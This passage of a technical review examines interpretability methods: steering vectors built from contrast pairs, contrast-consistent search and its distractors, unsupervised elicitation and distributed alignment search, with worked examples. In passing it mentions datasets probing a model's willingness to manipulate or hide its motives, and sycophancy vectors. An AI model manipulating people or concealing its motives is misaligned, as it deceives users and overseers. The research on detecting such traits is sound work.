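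Their remedy, contrastive covariance steering (unrelated to contrast-consistent search), needs no topic labels. It keeps only the parts of the vector that lie along directions where the target examples vary and examples of other concepts, on average, do not. On the skewed data, its vector was nearly perpendicular to the topic direction, with a cosine of 0.071, and it scored 0.543. The method does need labelled examples of other concepts to show which variation is common across concepts, so it replaces one kind of supervision with another.

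Plain CAA also subtracts one mean from another and can have the same fault. On AxBench's ordinary data, CAA scored 0.41 on Qwen3 8B and 0.48 on Gemma 2 9B, and filtering its vectors in this way raised the score by 0.28 to 0.36 points across the three models. Some of that gain may come from removing noise rather than confounds, but in one case the confound is fairly visible. Xenos and colleagues applied the model's output layer directly to each vector for "date-related programming" to see which tokens it promotes. The top three were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests" for CAA, and "=datetime", "_utc" and ".strftime" for the filtered vector.

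#### A vector for the label

A confound can also come from the answers. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) studied problems in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it. "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", whereas "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama 3.2 1B Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time, so it was right on nearly all the entailment problems and on none of the 4,957 contradictions.

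Yuan and Vlachos built a vector by subtracting the model's mean activation on problems it got wrong from its mean activation on problems it got right. Adding this vector on contradiction problems raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. This doesn't show that the model reasoned better, because a model that always answers "contradiction" would also score 100% on those problems. Adding the same vector on 500 entailment problems lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times.

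This happened because the model's successes were almost all entailment problems and its failures were contradiction problems, so subtracting failures from successes also subtracted one label from the other. The vector should therefore point towards "entailment", yet adding it produced contradictions. The sign is puzzling, but the vector clearly aligns with the labels. Better pairing could not have helped, because the model never solved a contradiction problem, which left no successes to pair with the failures of the same label.

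Two further tests support this reading. Adding the vector only at the token where the model gives its answer had the full effect, while adding it only during the written reasoning before the answer had none. On three other reasoning benchmarks, with 100 problems each, raising the output score of the favoured label by a constant gave the same accuracy as steering.

The evidence on steering strength is weaker. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixes contradictions without damaging entailment, and they report the collapse at a strength of 1.5. Yet their table lists 100% accuracy on the whole benchmark for strengths between 0.25 and 1, so weaker steering appears to have fixed contradictions without damaging entailment. The main test also covers only one small model. The results are convincing evidence that success on the target problems alone doesn't establish that a vector works, but the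 case that this vector was useless is less convincing.

#### Pairs written by a language model

Many researchers no longer write pairs themselves. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. To build one, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a language model a description of the trait and have it write the contrasting instructions and the questions. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, followed this design for 50 behaviours. For each behaviour, they combined 20 questions with five instructions that call for it and five that call for its opposite or for neutral behaviour, giving 200 examples. They took the difference in means at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B.

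Using the same questions on both sides holds topic roughly constant, but the instructions can change more than the intended trait. If a model told to be sycophantic also writes longer replies with more exclamation marks, length and punctuation become part of the sycophancy vector. The vector also depends on whether the comparison replies are opposite or neutral, as it did for Henry's "moral valence" pairs. Subtracting blunt replies from sycophantic ones gives a different vector from subtracting ordinary replies.

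Contrast pairs also reflect their author's idea of the trait. Braun's 36 datasets come from a collection that Perez and colleagues (2022) produced with language models. One dataset includes a question about whether the model would promise to be open about its real motives even if this made its goals harder to reach. The answer "No" counts as willingness to manipulate. But a model might also answer "No" because it denies having motives or goals, and the vector would then partly represent that denial.

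A language model that grades steered replies may miss errors in the contrast pairs if a similar model wrote them. If both models share a mistaken idea of sycophancy, for example, a vector for that mistaken idea will get high marks. Bas and Novak used GPT-4.1 as the grader, with separate criteria for each trait. Human ratings can partly check such grades. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 replies, and these ratings put five methods in the same order as a language model's ratings did. Agreement on single replies was only moderate, with a rank correlation of 0.548 for whether the concept was present.

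### Which vectors steer reliably

Even when CAA works on average, it may fail on many individual inputs. Braun measures how steering changes the model's preference between the two answers, which is the output score of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the score of the other. If this difference rises from −1 to 0.5, the effect of steering is 1.5. If it falls, steering has backfired on that question. Tan and colleagues found that steering backfired on a significant portion of inputs and that some behaviours could hardly be steered at all. Mostly the same behaviours were hard to steer in two different models, which suggests that the cause lies largely in the behaviour or its dataset.

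Braun looked for a way to predict from the training pairs how reliably a vector steers. One useful measure is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference within each pair. Vectors with higher similarity steer more reliably. Another is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the vector. Both results make sense if steering works best when the behaviour corresponds to one direction, since a single vector is then right for most inputs. The first measure can't be computed from two unpaired class means, because it depends on which activations belong together.

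A researcher cannot tell from the agreement among the differences what they have in common. If every pair in the toy example contrasted praise for a film with a complaint about a restaurant, all the differences would be (2, 6) apart from noise. They would agree almost perfectly, but the resulting vector would mostly represent topic.

Bas and Novak seem to contradict Braun, but the two studies probably measured different things. Across Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours, the gap between positive and negative examples was unrelated to how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour (correlation −0.045). This raw gap ignores the spread within each set. A gap of 2 separates two sets well if each has a standard deviation of 1, but hardly at all if each has a standard deviation of 10. They also correlated the gap with the final score for the behaviour instead of the improvement over the unsteered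 model, so behaviours that the model shows anyway count as successes. They describe the gap inconsistently too, sometimes as a difference in activations and sometimes as a difference in graded trait scores.

Using more pairs helps because averaging reduces noise. In the toy example, the difference from one matched pair is (2, 0) plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 in each coordinate, which is often enough to turn the vector by 30° or more. With 100 pairs, the noise shrinks to 0.14. Because noise adds length, the vector's typical length also falls, from 2.8 with one pair to 2.0 with 100. Bas and Novak likewise found that as they added examples, the gap between positives and negatives shrank while steering improved. For a vegan persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, and vectors from larger ones could be applied more strongly before the text deteriorated.

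More pairs reduce only the noise. If 10% of pairs have the wrong topic, a million pairs still give (2, 0.6).

### Whether behaviour determines the vector

CAA always returns the same vector for a given set of pairs. But Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that the model's behaviour under steering does not determine a unique vector for a concept such as politeness.

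They make three assumptions. The later layers must be smooth enough that a small change in the activation has an approximately linear effect on the output, the prompts must be varied enough to bring out different degrees of the trait, and steering must have some effect. Under the first assumption, adding λv changes the output scores by about λJv, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix of the rate at which each output score responds to each coordinate of the activation. If there is a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then

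J(v + v₀) = Jv

and the model behaves the same whether one steers with v or with v + v₀. Since any multiple of v₀ will do, there are infinitely many equivalent vectors. In the toy example, suppose that the later layers ignored the second coordinate entirely. Steering with (2, 0) and with (2, 4.8) would then have identical effects, and no amount of testing could show which is the sentiment direction.

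The algebra is correct, but the three assumptions don't guarantee that such a v₀ exists. A model has far more output scores than activation coordinates, so every direction could affect some score a little. J also differs between prompts, and v₀ would have to leave the scores unchanged for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore add that few directions matter much in practice, and report that activations from 200 prompts vary along only 57 to 139 directions, out of thousands. But 200 activations can't span more than 200 dimensions however the network uses them, and pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary may still have a strong effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown that the directions along which activations vary are the same as the directions that affect the output.

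They also ran experiments with five traits on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Adding a random vector perpendicular to v left the trait scores nearly unchanged. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and they count anything below 0.2 as negligible. The trait scores come from classifiers applied to the text, but the models' raw output scores did change. A perpendicular vector as long as v changed the raw scores by 54% to 105% as much as v did.

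Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that exchanging v for a random vector changed the output scores more than adding a perpendicular vector to it. The ratio of the smaller change to the larger was between 0.47 and 0.73. Geometry explains much of this difference. The distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times their length, so a model that responded equally to every direction would give a ratio of 0.71. The ratios for Qwen are close to this, between 0.67 and 0.73.

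Another experiment compared the CAA vector with a principal component from the same pairs. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine between the two was −0.54, yet the trait scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Vectors that point in largely opposite directions should push sentiment in opposite directions if both are effective. The classifier may therefore have registered little effect from either, although the paper presents the small difference as striking evidence that the two are equivalent.

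Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, so showing that a vector makes a model more polite, for example, does not establish that it is the model's politeness direction.

### What successful steering shows

Successful steering shows that the later layers respond to the vector in a specific way if comparable vectors fail. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared CAA with three controls: random vectors of the same length, vectors from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disrupt the model's output on unrelated prompts to the same degree. CAA increased the target behaviour on held-out prompts by an average of 0.124, while the gains from all three controls stayed near zero, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general.

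Shuffling the labels cannot rule out a confound, because it breaks the label's link to topic as well as to sentiment. A vector made mostly of topic would pass this control. A good vector can also fail it. Yuan and Vlachos found that a vector from shuffled labels "fixed" all the contradiction problems. Shuffling should leave a difference near zero, but they rescale every vector to a fixed length, which probably amplified a small remainder along the label direction to full strength.

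A steering vector's effect doesn't establish that the model uses the vector's direction in the same way without steering, because steering often takes activations well outside their normal range. Xenos and colleagues found that CAA worked best on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, when the added vector was 40% to 70% as long as the activation itself. Bas and Novak found that as they increased steering strength, traits became more pronounced up to a moderate strength and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. Across all their trials, steered replies averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for replies from a model told to adopt the persona. The damage can also build up over a conversation. When Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3 8B with CAA through conversations of 20 turns, the share of fluent replies dropped from 65% to 13% because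 the model began to repeat itself.

The vector may also produce the behaviour by a route the model would not normally take, for example by setting the answer label without changing the reasoning. In another model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, Yuan and Vlachos found that accuracy rose to between 94% and 100% after steering. They looked at individual answers and found that the vector had mainly made the model use the required answer format.

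A steering vector's failure also doesn't show that the model lacks a representation. With steering, Llama 3.1 8B scored an average of only 51 out of 100 for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, which Bas and Novak attribute to the difficulty of adding knowledge with a vector. But the same model scored 89 when they just told it whom to imitate, so the knowledge was in the model, and one vector at one layer did not bring it out.

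A researcher can test whether the model normally relies on a direction by deleting the activation's component along it, as in amnesic probing, and seeing what the model can no longer do. The researcher can also patch in the component from a different input. In the toy example, this replaces the first coordinate of a complaint, about −1, with the value from a favourable review, about +1, and leaves the second coordinate unchanged. Each coordinate then has a value that occurs in real reviews, whereas adding 10·(1, 0) would create an activation that no review produces.

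## Contrast pairs without labels

Annotators may be unable to label statements correctly as true or false, because nobody knows the answer or because they share a misconception. For such cases, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs pairs of contradictory statements but no labels.

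### Normalisation and the two losses

The researcher turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻), and saves the model's activation at the end of each. The two activations differ in whether the statement is true, but also in whether it ends in "Yes" or "No". To remove the effect of the answer word, CCS subtracts the mean of all "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for the "No" activations.

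Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No". The activations for "Are cats mammals?" are then (1, 5) and (−1, −5), and those for "Are cats reptiles?" are (−1, 5) and (1, −5). If "Yes" is right for half of the questions, the "Yes" activations average (0, 5), and normalisation, which subtracts this average, leaves only the truth coordinate. If "Yes" is right for 90% of them, the average is (0.8, 5), and the truth coordinate of a true "Yes" statement shrinks to 0.2. If "Yes" is always right, normalisation sets the truth coordinate to 0 as well. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets, which requires labels.

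CCS then fits a linear probe, p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), to the normalised activations. Instead of comparing p with labels, it minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The consistency loss is zero if the probabilities of the two statements add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so CCS also needs the confidence loss.

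Suppose that, with some noise, the normalised activations for "Are cats mammals?" are (1.1, 0.2) and (−0.7, 0.1), and that the probe has θ = (2, 0) and b = 0. The scores are 2.2 and −1.4, so p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If both statements had a probability of 0.5, the total loss would be 0.25. To answer the question, CCS averages its two estimates for "Yes", 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, and gets 0.85.

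A probe that gave 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" would have the same loss as one that gave 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", but the opposite answer. To decide which end of the axis meant "true", Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation was more accurate on the test set, which requires labels. They also describe how conjunctions of statements could, in principle, settle this without labels.

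### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, from movie reviews to commonsense reasoning. The table gives average accuracies for five language models of the time. They left a sixth, T0, out of the average because its training data included nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 62.8% |
| Zero-shot prompting, calibrated | 67.2% |
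| Top principal component of the pair differences | 70.1% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% |

Zero-shot prompting means asking the model a question and taking the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. Calibration shifts the threshold so that each answer is chosen half the time. CCS scored 4 points higher than calibrated prompting, but 12.5 points lower than a labelled probe on the same activations.

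Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the zero-shot accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They took this as initial evidence that CCS can recover knowledge that a model's output doesn't reflect. But the evidence is weak. The accuracy of CCS also fell, from 81.0% to 73.5%, when they used activations from the decoder, the part of the network that writes the answer. Correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models as wrongly answered ones, so the added text may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual.

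The principal component of the normalised differences x⁺ − x⁻ did almost as well as CCS, although it is found from their variation alone, without using the probabilities. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is often salient, meaning that it accounts for much of this variation. But the result also means that CCS's success may have little to do with the consistency of truth.

### Arbitrary properties also reach zero loss

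Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would satisfy these consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and define a probe by p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Then

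consistency loss = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

confidence loss = min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0

The confidence loss is zero because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is zero. For example, let h(q) be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. "Are cats birds?" has 12 letters, so the probe answers "Yes". "Is snow white?" has 11, so the probe answers "No". Both answers are wrong, but the loss is still zero.

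A second proof covers probes with intermediate probabilities. It converts any probe into one that gives any desired set of answers, by replacing p with 1 − p for both statements wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No" but leaves the consistency loss at 0.01. The original confidence loss would drop from 0.04 to 0.01, because it is low when either probability is near 0 but not when one is near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by squaring the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.01 in both cases.

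These proofs allow any function from statements to probabilities, whereas CCS normally fits a linear probe. A linear probe can't count letters unless the model represents something about their number along a suitable direction. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't show which probe CCS will learn, but a low loss is still no evidence that a probe detects truth.

### Distractors found instead of truth

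Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, each pair consisted of a movie review followed by the claim that its sentiment was "positive" or "negative". CCS, principal component analysis and k-means clustering all classified the reviews well. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%) for all three methods. The principal component and k-means now mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed". Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, also separated the two words, often with 100% accuracy.

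In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. This happened after one mention of her opinion with Chinchilla and T5, an older model, but took several mentions with a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. Logistic regression trained on labels continued to predict the sentiment well, so the activations still contained it.

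In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't include her opinion of the text. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her wrong answers for companies while classifying other topics well. The principal component and k-means mostly gave the right answers.

It's not clear that any of these probes tracked the model's representation of Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could predict her stated opinion by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one in the sentence about Alice. A probe that did either would be useless for finding out whether the statement is true.

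### How salience selects a direction

Alice's opinion causes trouble because agreement with her differs within every pair. If she thinks the review is positive, the statement ending in "positive" agrees with her and the one ending in "negative" doesn't. Matching excluded topic in the earlier toy example, but it cannot exclude agreement with Alice. Suppose the normalised activations are

activation = t·(1, 0) + a·(0, 3) + noise

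where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and a is +1 for statements that agree with Alice and −1 for the others. Alice is right half the time.

With labels, the difference in means is (2, 0), which is the truth direction, because the differences along agreement cancel between pairs where Alice is right and pairs where she is wrong. Without labels, a researcher can only subtract "negative" from "positive". The differences are then ±2 along truth and ±6 along agreement, and both average zero. The variance is 4 along truth and 36 along agreement, so the first principal component is agreement with Alice.

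In CCS, the confidence loss has a similar effect. If the probe's weights have length 1 and point along truth, a typical pair gets probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 and a loss of 0.27² = 0.07. Along agreement, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05 and the loss is 0.002. Without noise, longer weights would bring both losses arbitrarily close to zero, but training reaches a low loss sooner along agreement. Pairing limits the candidates to properties that change within pairs, and salience determines which one the probe finds. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) describes this as the assumption behind unsupervised probes, which require the desired feature to be the most salient difference within pairs, while labelled probes only require it to be present.

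Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the role of each CCS loss on Llama 2 7B. Across five datasets on which CCS reached 87–100% accuracy, the confidence loss alone reached 81–100%, but the consistency loss alone reached only 60–70%. Other ways of preventing the probe from giving 0.5 to everything didn't make up for the missing confidence loss. They found that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions in which activations vary a lot.

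Consistency does matter when the most variable direction is the wrong one. For statements about cities, read at the final full stop, the top principal component was only 51% accurate, while the second reached 97% and CCS reached 98%. Schouten and Bloem therefore replace the two losses in CCS with an eigenvalue problem, which ranks directions by how strongly the two members of a pair take opposite values. Their method is about as accurate as CCS and doesn't depend on random starting weights.

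The ranking can also reveal confounds that nobody added deliberately. On COPA, a set of questions about likely causes and effects, CCS did little better than chance. The top direction represented sentiment, because one answer was often more pleasant than the other. For the premise "The host served dinner to his guests", the answers "His guests went hungry" and "His guests were gracious" lay near opposite ends of this direction. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time. Someone still had to look at examples to recognise the first direction as sentiment, and to use labels to find that the second predicted truth.

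### Normalising within clusters

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) try to remove distractors before fitting the probe. They average the two activations of each pair, which cancels the truth signal but keeps whatever the two statements share, such as Alice's stated opinion. They then cluster the pairs by these averages and subtract the means for x⁺ and x⁻ separately within each cluster.

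In the toy example, in the group where Alice thinks the review is positive, every statement ending in "positive" agrees with her, so a = +1. The average of these statements is (0, 3), and subtracting it removes agreement with Alice. The difference between true and false statements remains because half of them are true and half are false.

"Banana" and "Shed" are harder to explain because the word is the same in both statements and should cancel in their difference. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the model may have a separate direction for a combination of features, such as "positive" occurring with "Banana". This combination changes within a pair, and normalising each group separately removes it as well.

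They tested their method on Mistral 7B with movie reviews. The table shows accuracy on sentiment:

| Distractor | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

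Clustering undid most of the damage caused by random words, but it barely helped the principal component method when the prompts included Alice's opinion. Her opinion also had less influence than in the earlier study. With ordinary normalisation, most CCS probes on Mistral classified sentiment no better than chance, yet only a few followed Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the experiment in which Alice dislikes capitalism on three models.

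Cluster normalisation did not make CCS less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On a set of claims designed to exploit common misconceptions, CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. With clustering, it was 65% and 76% accurate. Laurito and colleagues attribute the difference to the model simulating someone else's knowledge. But labelled probes were 81% accurate with both prompts, so truth seems to have been equally easy to read in both cases, and mentioning the professor may just have made it more salient.

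Simulated beliefs are a more general problem, because the beliefs of any coherent person satisfy the same consistency conditions as the truth. Burns suggested that a model would represent only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet.

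### Searching for coherent labels

Later work has tried to get answers out of models without probes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. For each example, the model is given all the others with their current labels and assigns a probability to this example's label. ICM adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same problem "true". Without the penalty, labelling everything "true" would score very well. The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or revises labels one at a time.

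Training on ICM's labels worked as well as training on correct labels for judging mathematical solutions and for TruthfulQA. ICM was about 80% accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human annotators. It did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, since nothing would have led the model to connect quality with the sun.

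*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this preference. It treats the pretrained model as a prior over ways of answering, so the most coherent answers are those with the shortest description under that prior. A person can state the sun rule simply, but the model, asked only to pick the better poem, would assign that rule a low probability as the meaning of "better".

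*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested CCS, principal components and several prompting methods on data closer to what users might face. It did not test fine-tuning on ICM's labels, but it included a prompting method that produces similarly accurate labels with less compute. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points when a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem. Most lost less than 5 points from extra punctuation and less than 2 from a change of tense, which fits the idea that more salient distractors do more harm. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, the answers from nearly all methods matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts.

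The same study varied the balance of correct and incorrect solutions in the training data. CCS got worse when all the solutions were correct, as the normalisation example would suggest, but when all were incorrect it did as well as or better than with balanced data. The researchers could not explain the second result. They also mixed maths problems with political value judgements that have no correct answer, and every unsupervised method was about as confident on the value judgements as on the maths.

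Imbalanced data is likely in practice, since someone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples. With training data that was 99% or 100% safe, no unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at separating malicious from safe sequences of computer commands. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, a task with no obvious connection to malicious code, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B version, where CCS reached 0.75 with balanced data.

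## Distributed alignment search and supervision by a causal hypothesis

Distributed alignment search (DAS) requires a hypothesis about how the network arrives at its answer, whereas a researcher who uses CCS needs to know only that two answers cannot both be correct. For "2*(3+5)=", the hypothesis might be a small program that adds the numbers in brackets, stores the sum and multiplies it by the number outside. DAS then looks for a subspace of an activation that holds the sum.

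### Swapping one variable

To test the hypothesis, the researcher runs the network on a base input, "2*(3+5)=", and a source (counterfactual) input, "3*(2+1)=". Their answers are 16 and 9. Replacing the program's sum for the base, 8, with its sum for the source, 3, makes the program compute 2·3 = 6. Neither input has this answer, so a network that gives 6 after the corresponding swap has not just copied the source's answer.

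Let b and s be the activations for the base and the source at the same layer and token position. DAS replaces b with

b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

where R is a matrix whose rows are perpendicular vectors of length 1. These rows span the subspace. Rb and Rs are the values of the base and the source within it, and multiplying their difference by Rᵀ turns it into a change to the whole activation. Everything in b that is perpendicular to the subspace stays the same.

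Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the network represents the inner sum along (0.6, 0.8) and the outer factor along (−0.8, 0.6). The base activation is 8·(0.6, 0.8) + 2·(−0.8, 0.6) = (3.2, 7.6), and the source activation is (−0.6, 4.2). With R = (0.6, 0.8), Rb is 8 and Rs is 3, so the swap gives (3.2, 7.6) − 5·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, 3.6). This is the activation for "2*(2+1)=", so the later layers should produce 6. Swapping a single coordinate would not work, because each coordinate depends on both the sum and the factor. Replacing only the second coordinate gives (3.2, 4.2), which represents a sum of 5.28 and a factor of −0.04.

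In practice, nobody knows R in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to learn it by gradient descent. For each pair, the program supplies the answer y* that the network should give after the swap, here 6. The researcher performs the swap with the current R and adjusts R to reduce

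L = −Σ log p(y*)

where p(y*) is the probability that the network assigns to y* after the swap, and the sum is over all pairs. The network's own weights do not change. This resembles training a probe, but a probe's label describes the input, whereas y* describes what the network should do after an intervention.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the program. IIA needs a baseline, because guessing is right half the time if the two possible answers are equally common. Input pairs with equal inner sums also raise the IIA, because a swap between them counts as a success even if it does nothing.

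### What the researcher supplies

The researcher chooses the hypothesis, the pairs of inputs, the location in the network and the dimension of the subspace.

Geiger and colleagues compared several hypotheses about a three-layer network that they had trained on sets of four objects. The network answers "yes" if the first two objects and the last two objects both match, or if neither pair does. The hypothesis that the network stores two variables, one for whether each pair matches, reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer. The hypothesis that it stores the identity of the first object stayed near 50%, which is chance. When they assigned the two match variables to groups of neurons instead of learned subspaces, the IIA was at most 73%.

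Even a perfect score does not establish what the subspace contains. In another experiment, a version of BERT predicted whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A subspace for whether the first word entails the second scored 100%. Geiger and colleagues then searched inside this subspace for the identity of the first word alone and reached 97–98%, so they concluded that it stored the two words separately rather than the relation between them. In the network for matching objects, the same kind of search stayed near chance, so that network seemed to store the relation itself. Without this second search, the two cases would have looked alike. All these scores are the best of three runs on the training data, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed more generally that many programs can fit one network.

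The choice of pairs can also favour the hypothesis, as Christopher Potts, one of the inventors of DAS, has argued. To look for the inner sum, researchers use only inputs of the form a*(b+c), because it is unclear what the inner sum of "(1+2)*(3+5)=" would be. Leaving out such inputs may make the hypothesis look better supported than it is. For example, if every input has the form a*(b+c), "the sum in brackets" and "the sum of the last two numbers" make identical predictions, and an IIA of 100% supports both equally. The input "(3+5)*2=" would separate them, since the sum in brackets is 8 and the sum of the last two numbers is 7.

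To choose a location, researchers often fit DAS at many layers and token positions and compare the scores. The more places they search, the more likely they are to find a high score by luck. Geiger and colleagues could not search all of BERT's token positions at once because the rotation matrix would have been too large, so they used only the position BERT uses for its final classification.

Larger subspaces tend to have higher IIA. In the object-matching network, IIA rose from 88% to 100% as Geiger and colleagues enlarged the subspaces. A later variant, Boundless DAS, learns the subspace's dimension as well as its directions.

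### A pathway that is normally dormant

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a learned subspace can pass the swapping test even if the network never uses it in normal operation. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. It computes three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and then the output

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third unit carries x to the output. The first unit also contains x, but the output doesn't depend on that unit. The second unit could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it is 0 for every input.

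Let x be 1 for the base and 5 for the source, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and the predicted output of 5. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the ignored unit with the dormant one. The source exceeds the base by 4/√2 along this direction, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activations and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, which is also the predicted answer.

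The swap along the mixed direction works because the ignored unit differs between the two inputs and the dormant unit can change the output. Swapping either unit alone leaves the output at 1. But in normal operation, no signal passes through the dormant unit. DAS trains R only on the final answer, so training does not favor the third unit over the mixed direction.

Large language models have many directions like the ignored unit. Each layer of GPT-2 Small contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore have no effect on anything the model computes later. Makelov and colleagues expect that if two parts of a network exchange information, almost any MLP between them will contain a direction that seems to carry it, even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

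They tested this with sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, in which the model should give the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues (2023) had found that GPT-2 Small represents whether the repeated name came first or second and uses this to choose the other name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to find a direction for name position in this MLP, and another in the residual stream after the same layer. The residual stream is the running total to which every block adds its output, so everything the network computes at a token position passes through it.

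They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on later components. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name and how often the model switched to the other name. A reduction of more than 100% means the swap usually reversed the preference.

| Swap | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
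| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when the ignored part is removed, while the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect. The two results are not exactly comparable, because at least one later component reads every direction in the residual stream. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues therefore counted as ignored whatever the three attention heads that copy the name do not read.

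In another experiment, the weights of the MLP were replaced with random numbers. The MLP still contained a direction that changed the model's behaviour, and the effect was even stronger than with the original weights. The existence of such a direction is therefore not evidence of what the MLP has learned.

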